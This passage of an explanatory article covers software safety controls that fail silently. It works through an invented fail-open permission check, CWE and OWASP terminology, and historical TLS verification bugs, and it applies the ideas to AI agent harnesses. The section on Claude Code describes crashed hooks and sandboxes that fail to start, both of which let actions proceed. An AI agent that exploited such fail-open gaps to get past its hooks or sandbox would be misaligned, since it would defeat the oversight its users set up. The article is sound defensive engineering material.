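# Safety controls that fail silently in software: names, cases and lessons for AI agent tools

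## What does it mean for a safety control to fail silently?

A safety control is a part of a system meant to prevent, limit or report harm. In software, a permission check restricts who may delete a file, a firewall restricts which network traffic may enter, an alarm reports that a disk is filling up, and a backup keeps a copy in case the original is lost. When a control breaks, everything else may keep running normally. If an online shop's payment page breaks, nobody can pay, and the owner hears about it within minutes. But if the shop loses the check that stops customers from reading each other's invoices, they can still read their own, and the shop appears to work normally.

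A demand is an occasion when a control has to act, such as when a stranger tries the office door, a disk dies, or a trainee tries to delete the company's accounts. A silent failure is a state in which a control would not act on a demand and nobody tells the people who rely on it. This state can exist before any harm has happened, and because demands are rare for many controls, it can last for months while the settings still list the control as on.

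### Open or closed, reported or unreported

Once a control has broken, something still has to happen to the action it was guarding. The control fails open if it lets the action through, and it fails closed if it blocks the action. A requirement for firewalls on STIG Viewer (2014), a site that republishes US Defense Department security rules, rules out failing open: a firewall that fails for any reason must stop forwarding traffic altogether or go on enforcing the rules it already had. (The second option shows that a breakdown inside a control need not force the choice. If enough of the control survives to apply the old rules, nothing has failed from the outside.)

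MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example of a product that keeps working after its protection fails. A network switch normally passes each message only to the part of the network where its recipient sits. When the switch's address table overflows, it may fall back to broadcasting every message, which lets an eavesdropper on the same network receive them all. The messages still reach their intended recipients. According to MITRE, designers often choose this behaviour because they want the product to "fail functional" and reduce administration and support costs.

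Whether anyone learns of the breakdown is a separate matter, though it is easy to run the two together. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), keep them apart: they classify a failure by what goes wrong with the service, and independently by whether a warning reaches the user. (Their word for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled". They use "silent failure" for a service that stops delivering anything at all, which is a different thing.)

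An office door with a card reader can fail in all four ways.

| | Someone gets a warning | Nobody gets a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails open | The lock releases and a lamp lights up in the guard's room. The guard comes down and checks cards by eye. | The lock no longer catches. Staff hold up their cards, hear the usual beep and walk in. So can anyone else. |
| Fails closed | The door stays shut. The reader's screen shows a fault and a phone number. | The door stays shut and the screen looks normal. Staff try their cards a few times, then ring reception. |

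A safety control failure is dangerous when it leaves the control open and nothing reports it. If a door wrongly stays locked, the people who can't get in soon complain, so the failure tends to come to light even without a warning lamp. Nobody complains about a door that wrongly opens, because the staff expected to get in and a thief has no reason to report the fault. The fault therefore lasts until someone deliberately tests the lock or a theft reveals it. In the meantime, the company may have sent its night guard home because it believes the door locks. MITRE describes this as "a false sense of security" among administrators, and it can make a broken control worse than no control. A warning lamp in the guard's room would not fix the lock, but the guard would know to watch the door.

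This ranking holds for controls that keep harm out, but not for a fire exit with an electric lock, where the dangerous failure is staying locked. If nobody tries the door until there is a fire, that failure is as bad as a lock that no longer catches.

Alarms and backups fit the table less neatly because they have no gate to open or shut. Their failure is probably best described as failing open, since the fire burns on with no alarm or the disk dies with no copy. They also show why people confuse the two questions. A smoke alarm is quiet both when there is no fire and when its battery is dead, so unless something else monitors the battery, a dead one makes the alarm fail open and silently at the same time. Avižienis and colleagues point out more generally that a mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of function.

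### A permission check that stops checking

Here is an invented example. A company keeps its documents in a file store. A separate program, the policy service, holds the rules about who may do what. Before the file store deletes a folder, it runs these six lines of Python:

```python
1  def may_delete(user, folder):
2      try:
3          return policy_service.ask(user, "delete", folder, timeout=2)
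4      except TimeoutError:
5          pass
6      return "allowed"
```

Line 3 sends the question to the policy service and returns its answer, "allowed" or "denied". If no answer comes within two seconds, Python raises an exception to signal an error. Line 4 catches the exception, line 5 does nothing, and line 6 returns "allowed". Whoever wrote this probably thought a slow network should not stop people from working.

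The file store writes each answer to a log. Its status page shows "File store: up", based on a test request to the home page every minute, and "Permission checks: on", based on the settings file. Ana, a manager, may delete folders, but Ben, a trainee, may not. On Monday morning the policy service hangs and stops answering.

| | Before Monday | After the service stops answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ana deletes a folder | The folder goes. | The folder goes, after a two-second wait. |
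| Ben tries to delete a folder | A message: "You do not have permission." | The folder goes, after a two-second wait. |
| Log | "ana delete allowed", "ben delete denied" | "ana delete allowed", "ben delete allowed" |
| Status page | File store: up. Permission checks: on. | File store: up. Permission checks: on. |

Suppose Ben first tries on Thursday. Since Monday, Ana and her colleagues have been deleting folders they had the right to delete, and nothing has looked wrong except a short wait. None of those requests was a demand, because the right answer to each was "allowed" anyway. By the time Ben makes the first request that the control should refuse, it has been failing silently for three days.

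The log is misleading. Its entry for Ben is word for word what the file store would write if someone had given him permission, so an investigator who reads it the following week will start by asking who changed Ben's rights. The only sign of the failure is that the log has no "denied" entries since Monday, and a few days without one are normal in a company where people seldom request files they aren't allowed to open.

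To make the failure loud, change line 5:

```python
5          alert_on_call("No answer from policy service")
```

The check still fails open, so Ben would still succeed if he tried while the policy service was down. But permitted requests run through the same code as forbidden ones, so the first alert goes out on Monday, when Ana deletes her first folder. An engineer then has three days to restart the service before Ben tries.

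To make the failure closed, leave line 5 as it was and change line 6:

```python
6      return "denied"
```

Now neither Ben nor Ana can delete anything. Ana sees "You do not have permission", which is false, and the log now has a false entry about her instead of Ben. Nobody has received a warning, but Ana calls the help desk before lunch. With both changes, the check fails closed and reports the failure. Each change is one line, and making one does not make the other.

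Published teaching examples follow the same pattern. In OWASP's *Fail Securely*, a guidance page from a software-security non-profit, a program marks the user as an administrator, then runs code that may fail before checking whether the user really is one. If the code fails, the user stays an administrator. The page recommends starting with the user marked as not an administrator. This follows a general rule that a security check can end in permission, refusal or an exception, and an exception should have the same result as a refusal. SANS's *Top 25 Series Rank 15 Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions*, from a security-training institute, describes a program that reads a user's role from a database as a number. If the text in the database is not a number, the program catches the exception and does nothing, and a programmer's comment at that point says this should not happen.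 The role keeps its starting value of zero, which stands for administrator.

Both programs fail open, but the OWASP version logs the exception, while the SANS version records nothing. Whether the OWASP version fails silently depends on who reads the log. Under the definition, a failure is silent if the people relying on the control don't find out about it, and they won't if nobody opens the log. The remedy on the OWASP page changes what happens to the action but leaves the logging as it was, so it doesn't affect who finds out.

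Real code is harder to judge than the six lines suggest, partly because a control can fail on only some requests. If the policy service is overloaded on Monday mornings, some answers will take longer than two seconds, and the check will let those requests through while it handles the rest correctly. Whether a failing control allows or blocks a request can also depend on the fault. Line 4 catches only timeouts. If the policy service's machine refuses the connection, Python raises a different exception, `may_delete` returns no answer, and the outcome depends on how the calling program handles the exception. OWASP also warns that an error elsewhere can stop the program from ever calling the check.

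### Defeated, weak and missing controls

Harm can get past a control in ways that are not silent failure, and the file store can illustrate them.

Suppose Ben steals Ana's password, signs in as Ana and deletes the accounts. The check ran, the policy service answered, and the answer was right for Ana, so Ben has defeated a working control. One way to tell this from a silent failure is to send an ordinary forbidden request. A control that has failed open allows the request from anyone, while a working control blocks it, even if a thief with a stolen password could get past. An attacker can also cause a silent failure and then exploit it. For example, someone could flood the policy service with traffic until it stops answering, and the six lines above would then allow every request. MITRE likewise gives a spoofing attack as one way for the switch's table to overflow.

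Now suppose the file store's manual states that the check covers deletion but not overwriting. Ben opens every document in the accounts folder and replaces its contents with blanks. The company has lost as much as before, but the control worked as described. Avižienis and colleagues observe that developers sometimes deliberately choose limited protection, or none, because of cost or ease of use. An openly weak control may be a poor choice, but a buyer who reads the manual can see the gap and add another control to cover it. When a control fails silently, it departs from its description, so reading the manual more carefully does not reveal the gap.

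Finally, the company might never have installed a permission check. If everyone knows that, nobody relies on one, and they may keep the accounts elsewhere. If the managers wrongly believe they bought one, this is as dangerous as a silent failure but easier to discover, because the check is missing from the list of installed controls. Reading that list would not reveal the fault in the six lines above, because the check is listed, its code is in place and its setting is "on". A check that someone installed and later switched off without telling anyone is also a silent failure, because people still rely on it.

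### Agents, harnesses, hooks and sandboxes

The same distinctions apply to the controls around AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model (a program that generates text) chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and other software carries them out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes such systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems (CAISI, 2026). The software around the model is called the agent harness. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, it offers the model a set of tools, runs approved actions and returns the results. *What is an agent harness?* finds that people do not yet use the term consistently.

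A hook is a user's own script that the harness runs at a set point. A hook that runs just before each command, for instance, can block a deletion. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a process can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits.

In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, if a hook crashes or its script is missing, the action goes ahead by default on most events. When this happens before a tool call, an error notice also appears in the transcript, the running record of the session, so the hook fails open but the failure is reported to anyone reading the transcript. Setting the hook's `onFailure` option to "block" makes it fail closed.

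Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user turns it on. It covers only shell commands, while hooks and the agent's own file tools run outside it, a limit Anthropic states openly in its documentation. If a user turns the sandbox on and it cannot start because a component is missing, commands run without it by default. According to one version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows a warning when this happens, so the sandbox fails open but the failure is reported. A setting named `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup instead.

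## What do engineers call this kind of failure?

No field has a settled name for a control that would not act when needed and gives no sign of it. Security engineers, maintenance planners and the people who protect power grids have each named the part of the problem they meet at work, and some of the names conflict. "Fail-silent" describes a desirable property in one field, and "hidden failure" has opposite meanings in two others. The names can be tried on the invented file store, whose permission check returned "allowed" whenever the policy service failed to reply. The service hung on Monday, and on Thursday Ben, the trainee, deleted a folder.

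### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Lecturers still teach from the list, which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces on slides for a university security course. One of the eight, fail-safe defaults, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that nobody has access unless something grants it. The 1975 paper credits the idea to E. Glaser, in 1965.

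The argument for the rule depends on who notices a mistake. Suppose the file store lists the people who may delete folders, and an administrator misspells Ana's name. Ana can't delete anything, so she complains. If the store instead lists the people who may not delete folders, and the administrator misspells Ben's name, Ben can delete whatever he likes and nobody has a reason to check the list. Saltzer and Schroeder write that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes people tends to allow access, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Under another of the eight principles, which recommends small and simple designs, they explain that normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access, so it rarely exercises the faulty path. They therefore thought it necessary to read protection software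 line by line.

The link between failing open and going unnoticed has been in print since 1975, but "fail-safe defaults" names a rule for designers, not a failure. The file store's policy service follows the rule by granting permissions one by one, but line 6 of the check breaks it by granting access whenever the service doesn't respond. (The rule was meant to cover a system's inner workings as well as its outward appearance, so it applies to line 6.) The rule also doesn't require a warning. If line 6 returned "denied", the store would comply, but Ana would still read a false message about her permissions.

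*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a later review, illustrates the rule with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. As with the fire exit's electric lock, the designer has to decide what "safe" means in each direction.

### Five entries in the CWE catalogue

MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that numbers and defines each type of software weakness. Programmers and vulnerability databases use the numbers as labels. Five entries describe weaknesses close to silent failure.

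CWE-636 is the entry with the switch that falls back to broadcasting. MITRE defines it as a design that, after an error, puts the product into a less secure state than other available options, for example by selecting the weakest encryption or the most permissive access rules. Until October 2026 its title was "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". Version 5.0 of the catalogue removed "Failing Open" from the title and kept it only as an alternate term, which MITRE labels "impact-oriented". The label seems right, because "failing open" describes what happens to the guarded action, while the definition describes a design decision.

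MITRE gives a web browser as one real example of software trying to "fail functional". The browser tied each site's name to one network address, which stops a hostile site from later pointing its name at another machine. When connection attempts failed, the browser dropped the tie, presumably so that pages would still load. An attacker could then bypass the rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data.

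CWE-636 covers only errors or failures that happen while the product is running, so it excludes a check that an administrator switched off and forgot. It applies whether or not the failure produces a warning. A crashed hook in Claude Code, which leaves a notice in the transcript, fits the definition as well as a check that fails without a trace. The entry mentions a "false sense of security" only as a consequence, which follows only if nobody reads a notice of the failure.

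Going by its title, CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure", should be the entry for the whole class. MITRE's *CWE-693* covers three situations:

- The product has no mechanism against a certain class of attack.
- The mechanism provides some defence, but less than its makers intended.
- The mechanism works, but the developer has not applied it on some path through the code.

The file store's check fits none of these well. It exists, it runs before every deletion, and it worked as intended until Monday. One could stretch "less than intended" to include it, but that would treat a check that had stopped working as merely weak. The definition also concerns "directed attacks", which leaves out a trainee's slip. MITRE discourages people from labelling real vulnerabilities with this entry because it is abstract and often misused. CWE-636 is not among its subentries, so the catalogue keeps "failing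 open" and "protection mechanism failure" in separate branches. According to a note in the entry, nobody has studied such failures comprehensively, and the weaknesses of protection mechanisms may be quite different from those the mechanisms are supposed to guard against.

MITRE's CWE-455, "Non-exit on Failed Initialization", is much narrower. It covers a product that meets a security-relevant error while starting up, such as a badly formatted settings file, and keeps running less securely than the administrator intended. Claude Code continuing to run after its sandbox fails to start is a close match, and the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Again, the definition has no condition about warnings, so this failure fits whether or not a message appears.

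In MITRE's code example for this entry, a database timeout leaves a user's number unset, and the user becomes an administrator in much the same way as in the SANS example. The example is a little odd because the lookup seems to happen for each user rather than when the program starts. MITRE calls the weakness under-studied and says published examples are hard to find. GCVE's *CWE-455 Non-exit on Failed Initialization*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists four. The newest, from July 2026, is a start-up failure that bypasses the security policy of AWS API MCP Server, a program that gives AI assistants access to Amazon's cloud services.

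CWE-252, "Unchecked Return Value", is the name for code that calls a function and ignores the value it returns. Many functions report failure only through that value, so a program that ignores it does not detect the failure. MITRE's *CWE-252* is the official entry, and the University of Bamberg's *CWE-252 Unchecked Return Value* reproduces its wording. The entry attributes the habit to programmers assuming that a call can never fail, or that it doesn't matter if it does. In its example, a program calls a function to give up its special privileges but doesn't check whether the call succeeded. If the call fails, the program keeps those privileges, though the programmer believed it had given them up.

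That example is clearly a silent failure, but CWE-252 is both too broad and too narrow to name this kind of failure. It includes ignored return values that have nothing to do with safety, such as one reporting a failed attempt to change the colour of a window. It also excludes programs that check the value but misinterpret it, which MITRE lists separately as *CWE-253*, "Incorrect Check of Function Return Value". Neither entry covers the file store's check, because Python raised an exception and the code caught it.

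MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers insecure default settings that the maker expects an installer or administrator to change, so protection can be missing even though nothing has broken. MITRE explains that developers often make a product as open and easy to use as possible, assuming that someone will tighten it later. One of its examples is a tool for browsing databases whose default mode exposes a web server to the network, where others can send queries to the database. Such a default is a silent failure if people believe they are protected, as when a new administrator wrongly assumes that a predecessor changed the setting, but not if the administrator knows it is open.

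### Two OWASP categories

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) sorts CWE entries into ten broad categories, two of which might fit this kind of failure. A02, "Security Misconfiguration", rose from fifth place in the 2021 edition to second. The definition reproduced in myctrl.tools' *A02 Security Misconfiguration* is a system, application or cloud service set up incorrectly from a security perspective. A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", is new, and OWASP says it covers improper error handling, logical errors and failing open.

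The lists of members are less tidy than the titles. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* has 24 entries, among them CWE-636 and CWE-252. It also has an entry called "Detection of Error Condition Without Action", which is a good name for lines 4 and 5 of the file store's check, where the code catches the timeout and does nothing. But division by zero is on the list too, as are error messages that reveal secrets, and neither needs to involve a control. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A02:2025* has 16 entries, including passwords in configuration files and leftover debugging code, and none of the five above. One would expect to find an insecure default under misconfiguration, yet CWE-1188 is not there, and neither it nor CWE-455 seems to belong to any of the ten categories. CWE-693 sits under a different heading, "Insecure Design". (MITRE took these memberships from the mappings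 OWASP cited and plans to work with OWASP on improving them, so they may change.)

OWASP has a separate category for missing warnings, A09, "Security Logging & Alerting Failures". It added the word "alerting" in 2025, reasoning that even great logging is of little use for spotting security incidents if it triggers no alert. The file store's failure therefore belongs under both A10, because the check let Ben through, and A09, because no one heard about it. The boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp, since Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), a training company's blog post, paraphrases A10 as including an application that fails to identify a problem when it occurs. But an application can also identify a problem without alerting anyone, as the file store did.

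### Unsignalled failures and fail-silent components

In dependable computing, a failure that gives no warning is called an "unsignalled failure". Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

In the file store, lines 5 and 6 are a fault, which lies dormant as long as the policy service answers. On Monday the first timeout activates the fault, and the store is in error. But Ana still gets the right answers, if two seconds late, so apart from the delay there is no failure until Thursday, when the check gives Ben a wrong answer. Strictly, then, "unsignalled failure" describes Thursday. The days before, when an engineer could still have prevented the loss, are the time of a latent error, meaning one that is present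 but undetected. (Even that is not a perfect fit. Python did detect the timeout, and line 5 threw the information away.)

The strict reading matters for controls that are rarely needed. A backup system may have a latent error for a year and never produce a failure in this sense, because no disk broke that year. On the other hand, "unsignalled failure" includes many events that involve no control, such as an online shop adding up a bill wrongly and showing the total without a warning.

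The phrase "fail-silent" can confuse people who move between the fields. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a desirable property, because by silence they mean that no output arrives. Suppose three computers each send an aircraft's speed to the autopilot once a second. If a broken one stops sending, the autopilot can use the other two. If it keeps sending wrong numbers, the autopilot first has to work out which computer to ignore. Avižienis and colleagues call this "babbling", and they give silence, as opposed to babbling, as an example of a controlled way to fail. So an engineer from this field who hears that a permission check "fails silently" may think that is a good property.

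The property only helps with a component that normally sends output all the time, which a smoke alarm does not. The term "fail-safe" can also mislead. Here it describes a system whose failures are nearly all minor, meaning that the harm they do is about as great as the benefit of correct service, and it has nothing to do with defaults.

### Dangerous undetected failures

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection for machinery and industrial plants, such as a valve that shuts off the gas when the pressure gets too high. Its basic standard, IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), classifies failures of this equipment as safe or dangerous, and as detected or undetected. A safe failure triggers the protection when it isn't needed or keeps the plant in a safe state, as when the valve closes by itself and production stops. A dangerous failure prevents the protection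 from acting when it is needed, as when the valve sticks open. These categories are close to those in the office door's table, where the lock that no longer catches corresponds to "dangerous undetected".

Engineers attach rates to the four kinds and calculate with them. Write S for the rate of safe failures, DD for dangerous detected ones and DU for dangerous undetected ones. Two ratios then describe a piece of equipment:

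```
diagnostic coverage   = DD / (DD + DU)
safe failure fraction = (S + DD) / (S + DD + DU)
```

Suppose a valve with its electronics has 5 safe and 5 dangerous failures per million hours, and its automatic self-tests detect 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. Its diagnostic coverage is 80%, and its safe failure fraction is 9 out of 10, or 90%. If better self-tests detected the fifth as well, both figures would reach 100%, although the valve would fail dangerously as often as before. The safe failure fraction counts detected dangerous failures together with safe ones on the assumption that the system or an operator then acts in time, so a failure that only triggers an alert in an empty control room should not be counted this way.

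"Dangerous undetected failure" names both the danger and the lack of detection, which no single security term does. But DU rates describe random hardware failures, which come from wear and chance. The standard classes a programming mistake or a wrong setting as a systematic failure, and it sets requirements on how people design, check and change a system to limit such failures. No DU rate would therefore include the failure of the file store's check, even though it is dangerous and undetected in the ordinary sense. The meaning of "undetected" also varies. The standard's definitions count a failure as detected if an inspection or a periodic manual test finds it, but the usual calculations count any failure that the automatic self-tests miss as undetected.

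### Hidden failures in aircraft and power grids

In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), written for the US Department of Defense, the United Airlines engineers Nowlan and Heap call a function hidden if the operating crew would not notice its loss during their normal duties. They call the loss of such a function a hidden failure. They distinguish two ways this can happen, and an aircraft engine's fire protection has both. The fire detector works whenever the engine runs, but it signals the crew only if it senses a fire, so they would not notice if it broke. The extinguisher is not used until there is a fire, so the crew does not find out whether it works until then.

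In Nowlan and Heap's account, a hidden failure does no direct harm but exposes the equipment to a multiple failure, such as an engine fire when the extinguisher is already broken. They count the broken extinguisher as the first failure and the fire as the second. Maintenance planners need this definition because they have to schedule a search for the broken extinguisher before a fire starts. For Avižienis and colleagues, by contrast, a broken control that nobody has yet needed has an error but not a failure.

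The definition doesn't restrict the cause or the type of equipment, so it seems to extend easily to software. It also specifies that the operating crew are the ones who have to notice the failure. A fault that shows up only in a maintenance record in the hangar is still hidden from the pilots, just as "ben delete allowed" in a log that nobody opens is hidden from Ana. The term isn't limited to protection, though, since a spare pump can also have a hidden failure.

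"Hidden failure" has a different meaning in power grids, where a protective relay monitors a power line and orders a circuit breaker to disconnect it when there is a short circuit. Phadke and Thorp (1996), in *Expose Hidden Failures to Prevent Cascading Outages*, use the term for a lasting defect that makes a relay wrongly disconnect equipment in response to some other event on the grid. For example, a backup relay normally waits about a second after sensing a distant short circuit, so that the relay nearest the fault has time to act. If the backup relay's timer breaks, the defect may go unnoticed for years, until a distant short circuit occurs and the relay immediately disconnects a healthy line. The remaining lines then have to carry that line's load as well as their own, and may overload.

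Nowlan and Heap's extinguisher does too little when it is needed, while Phadke and Thorp's relay disconnects when it shouldn't. Both defects stay hidden during normal operation until an unusual event exposes them at the worst moment. In a paper on relays, "hidden failure" therefore does not necessarily mean that the protection was missing. An unneeded disconnection can be the dangerous way for a grid's protection to fail, much as staying locked is for a fire exit.

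### Gray failures

Huang and colleagues (2017), most of them at Microsoft, introduced the last of these terms in *Gray Failure*, a paper about large cloud systems. Monitors in these systems probe each component and restart or replace it if it seems dead, but they can miss a component that is only partly working. For example, a storage server may answer the monitor's short test message promptly while customers' programs wait forever for their files. The paper calls this differential observability, meaning that the system appears unhealthy to at least one program that uses it but healthy to the monitor.

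This fits the file store's status page, which kept showing "File store: up" and "Permission checks: on" all week. The other half of the definition is harder to fit, because it requires somebody to experience a problem. Ana noticed only a short wait and Ben got what he asked for, so everything seemed fine to them, as it did on the status page.

The term "gray failure" fits a control that fails closed without warning much better than one that fails open. When the office door stays shut while its screen looks normal, the staff outside know that something is wrong, but the system doesn't detect it. One lesson from the paper also applies to controls that fail open: a healthy reading on a monitor reflects only the requests that monitor sends, which may never include the kind that matters.

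### The terms side by side

The terms differ mainly in whether they describe the cause of a failure, the resulting state, or the visibility of that state.

| Term | Cause | Resulting state | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | A design rule against one cause | No | No |
| Not failing securely (CWE-636) | A design decision | Less secure after an error | No |
| Protection mechanism failure (CWE-693) | Missing, partial or unapplied protection | No | No |
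| Non-exit on failed initialization (CWE-455) | An error at start-up that the product ignores | Less secure than intended | No |
| Unchecked return value (CWE-252) | A programming habit | No | Only the program's own view |
| Insecure default (CWE-1188) | A maker's choice that nobody changed | Insecure from the start | No |
| OWASP A02 | Wrong set-up | No | No |
| OWASP A10 | Poor handling of errors | Failing open, among others | In part |
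| Unsignalled failure | No | Wrong service of any kind | No warning |
| Latent error | No | Faulty inside, service may still be correct | Not detected |
| Fail-silent | No | No output | No |
| Dangerous undetected failure | Random hardware faults, where rates apply | Protection would not act | Not detected |
| Hidden failure (maintenance) | No | Function lost | Not evident to the crew |
| Hidden failure (relays) | A lasting defect | Protection would act wrongly | Not evident until another event |
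| Gray failure | No | Unhealthy for some users | Users see it, the monitor does not |

No single term covers the whole class. Such a term would have to include the file store from Monday onwards, a check that an administrator switched off and forgot, and a smoke alarm with a dead battery. It would also have to stop applying to each of them once the people who rely on it are warned. None of the CWE entries meets this last condition, because they apply with or without a warning. "Unsignalled failure" meets it but doesn't cover the days before the first wrong answer.

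"Dangerous undetected failure" is the closest term in meaning, since it requires both that the protection would not act and that nobody has noticed. But it is mainly a hardware term, and its failure rates don't count a forgotten switch. "Hidden failure", as Nowlan and Heap use it, is the closest in scope. It covers all three examples, whatever the cause, and applies even before the protection is needed. However, it isn't limited to safety controls, and power engineers use the same name for something else.

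Records of software vulnerabilities carry CWE numbers, which mostly describe causes. A search for CWE-636 therefore returns controls that failed open and raised an alarm as well as controls that failed open unnoticed, and it misses controls that somebody left off.

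## How can a control be switched on and still do nothing?

The file store's permission check failed because its code treated a missing answer as permission. Programmers have made nearly the same mistake in software that protects passwords and payments. A control can also be on and do nothing in at least four other ways: the program can skip the check, a setting can mean something other than its name suggests, a rule can have no program enforcing it, or a status display can show that a protection is switched on when it isn't working.

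Several of the best-documented cases come from TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a program connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a file that links the bank's name to a public key. The program should check that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate, that the certificate names the bank, and that the server holds the matching private key. If any of these checks is missing, someone who controls the network in between, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, may be able to pose as the bank, read the password and pass everything on. This is a man-in-the-middle attack. Legitimate connections still open and encrypt as usual when a check is missing, because the check matters only when a certificate or signature is false, which most people rarely encounter.

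### An error code that counts as success

OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for TLS. Its function `EVP_VerifyFinal` checks a signature and returns 1 if the signature is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and -1 if the check itself ran into an error, for example because the signature was too garbled to read. In C, the language of the library, a condition treats 0 as false and every other number as true. Until January 2009, several functions inside OpenSSL handled the answer roughly like this:

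```c
if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(...))
    reject_connection();
else
    continue_connection();
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the program rejects the connection only if the result is 0 and continues if it is -1. The program therefore accepted garbled signatures, although it still rejected forged ones that were correctly formatted.

OpenSSL's advisory, *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009), credits Google's security team with reporting the bug. It affected connections to servers with two types of key, DSA and ECDSA. An attacker between the user and the server could send a malformed signature, and the user's program would open the connection as if it had reached the real server. FreeBSD's *OpenSSL incorrectly checks for malformed signatures* (2009) lists every release of that operating system as affected. The fix treats any result of 0 or less as a failure.

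OpenSSL's developers had misread a function from their own library. Oracle's *CVE-2008-5077* (2009) records a similar vulnerability in BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses. BIND's developers had not properly checked the result of another OpenSSL function. The way OpenSSL reports errors probably contributed to these mistakes.

GnuTLS, another TLS library, had the same kind of fault until March 2014. Its function `check_if_ca` checks whether the holder of a certificate may issue certificates to others. It returned 1 for yes and 0 for no, but after an internal error it returned a negative error code. The code that called it treated only 0 as a no, so an error counted as a yes. According to Red Hat's *Is there a fix for GnuTLS GNUTLS-SA-2014-2 and CVE-2014-0092?*, an attacker could craft a certificate that GnuTLS would accept for any site the attacker chose, and the library would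 report a successful verification. A program that logged the result would have logged a success, just as the file store logged "ben delete allowed".

Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos, an engineer at Red Hat, found the fault during an audit of GnuTLS. It affected all versions, according to the project's notice, reproduced in Vumetric's *CVE-2014-0092*. Hoger (2014), in *GnuTLS GNUTLS-SA-2014-2*, announced the corrected versions on 3 March. In *CVE-2014-0092 (GNUTLS-SA-2014-2)*, mancha (2014) adapted the fix for an older version by adding only 11 lines and removing 6. An internal error now produces the same result as a failed check, as OWASP recommends for exceptions in security checks.

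### A check that the program jumps over

Apple's fault of the same year has become a standard teaching example. In one common way of opening a TLS connection, the server creates a temporary key and signs it with the private key that belongs to its certificate. The signature proves that the temporary key comes from the owner of the certificate. A function in Apple's operating systems was supposed to check it. The Google engineer Adam Langley explained the fault from Apple's published source code in ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post on his blog. Shortened, with line numbers added, the code is:

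```c
1   if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &serverRandom)) != 0)
2       goto fail;
3   if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
4       goto fail;
5       goto fail;
6   if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)
7       goto fail;
8   ...    /* here the function checks the signature */
9   fail:
10  ...    /* here it frees some memory */
11  return err;
```

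Lines 1, 3 and 6 prepare the data for the signature check. Each step stores an error number in `err`, with 0 for success. The instruction `goto fail` jumps to line 9, and the function then returns `err`. In C, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement. Line 4 therefore runs only after an error, but line 5 runs whenever line 3 succeeds, despite its indentation. `err` is then 0, so the function skips the signature check in line 8 and returns 0, the result for a valid signature.

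An attacker could send the bank's real certificate, which is public, and then sign the temporary key with any key, or leave out the signature. Langley didn't think certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only a certificate it already knows, would have stopped this, because the certificate was the right one. TLS 1.2, the newest version at the time, used a different function without the fault. But if a program also accepted older versions, the attacker could choose one of those.

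Apple released a fix for iPhones on 21 February 2014. *goto fail* (2014) quotes Apple's notice, which described the change as "restoring missing validation steps" and gave no details of how the fault was found. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-1266* (2014) lists the affected systems as iOS 6 before 6.1.6, iOS 7 before 7.0.6, Apple TV 6 before 6.0.2 and OS X 10.9 before 10.9.2. Most software on those systems used the faulty function, though Chrome and Firefox did not. Connections opened normally, so users saw no sign of trouble. To let them check, Langley set up a server that sent a correct certificate but signed with the wrong key. Any browser that could load the page had the bug.

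Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asked in *Goto Fail* (2014) whether someone had inserted the extra line by accident or on purpose. Langley thought it was just a mistake. (Some software skips a check by design, as browsers do when they can't find out whether an authority has revoked a certificate and carry on anyway.)

### A setting that means something else

Programs use libcurl, the library behind the download tool curl, to fetch data from web addresses. It has two options for checking certificates. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` determines whether libcurl checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, and it takes yes or no. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` determines whether libcurl compares the name in the certificate with the name of the site, and it takes a number. In April 2012 PayPal released a new version of a payment toolkit for online shops, with these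 two lines in the language PHP:

```php
curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, TRUE);
curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, TRUE);
```

The previous version had `FALSE` in both places and accepted any certificate, so this was evidently meant as a repair. The first line works as intended. In the second, PHP converts `TRUE` to 1, but libcurl needed a 2 to check the name fully. With a 1, it accepted a certificate with the wrong name, so an attacker could pose as PayPal with a valid certificate for any domain, such as one the attacker owned. Both checks are on by default, so the toolkit would have been safe if PayPal's programmers had deleted the two lines.

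The example comes from a study of software other than web browsers. In 2012, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, reported on programs for Windows, Linux, Android and iOS. They redirected each program's connections to an old laptop that posed as the real server and presented three certificates:

- one that the researchers had signed themselves, with the right name
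- one that they had signed themselves, with a wrong name
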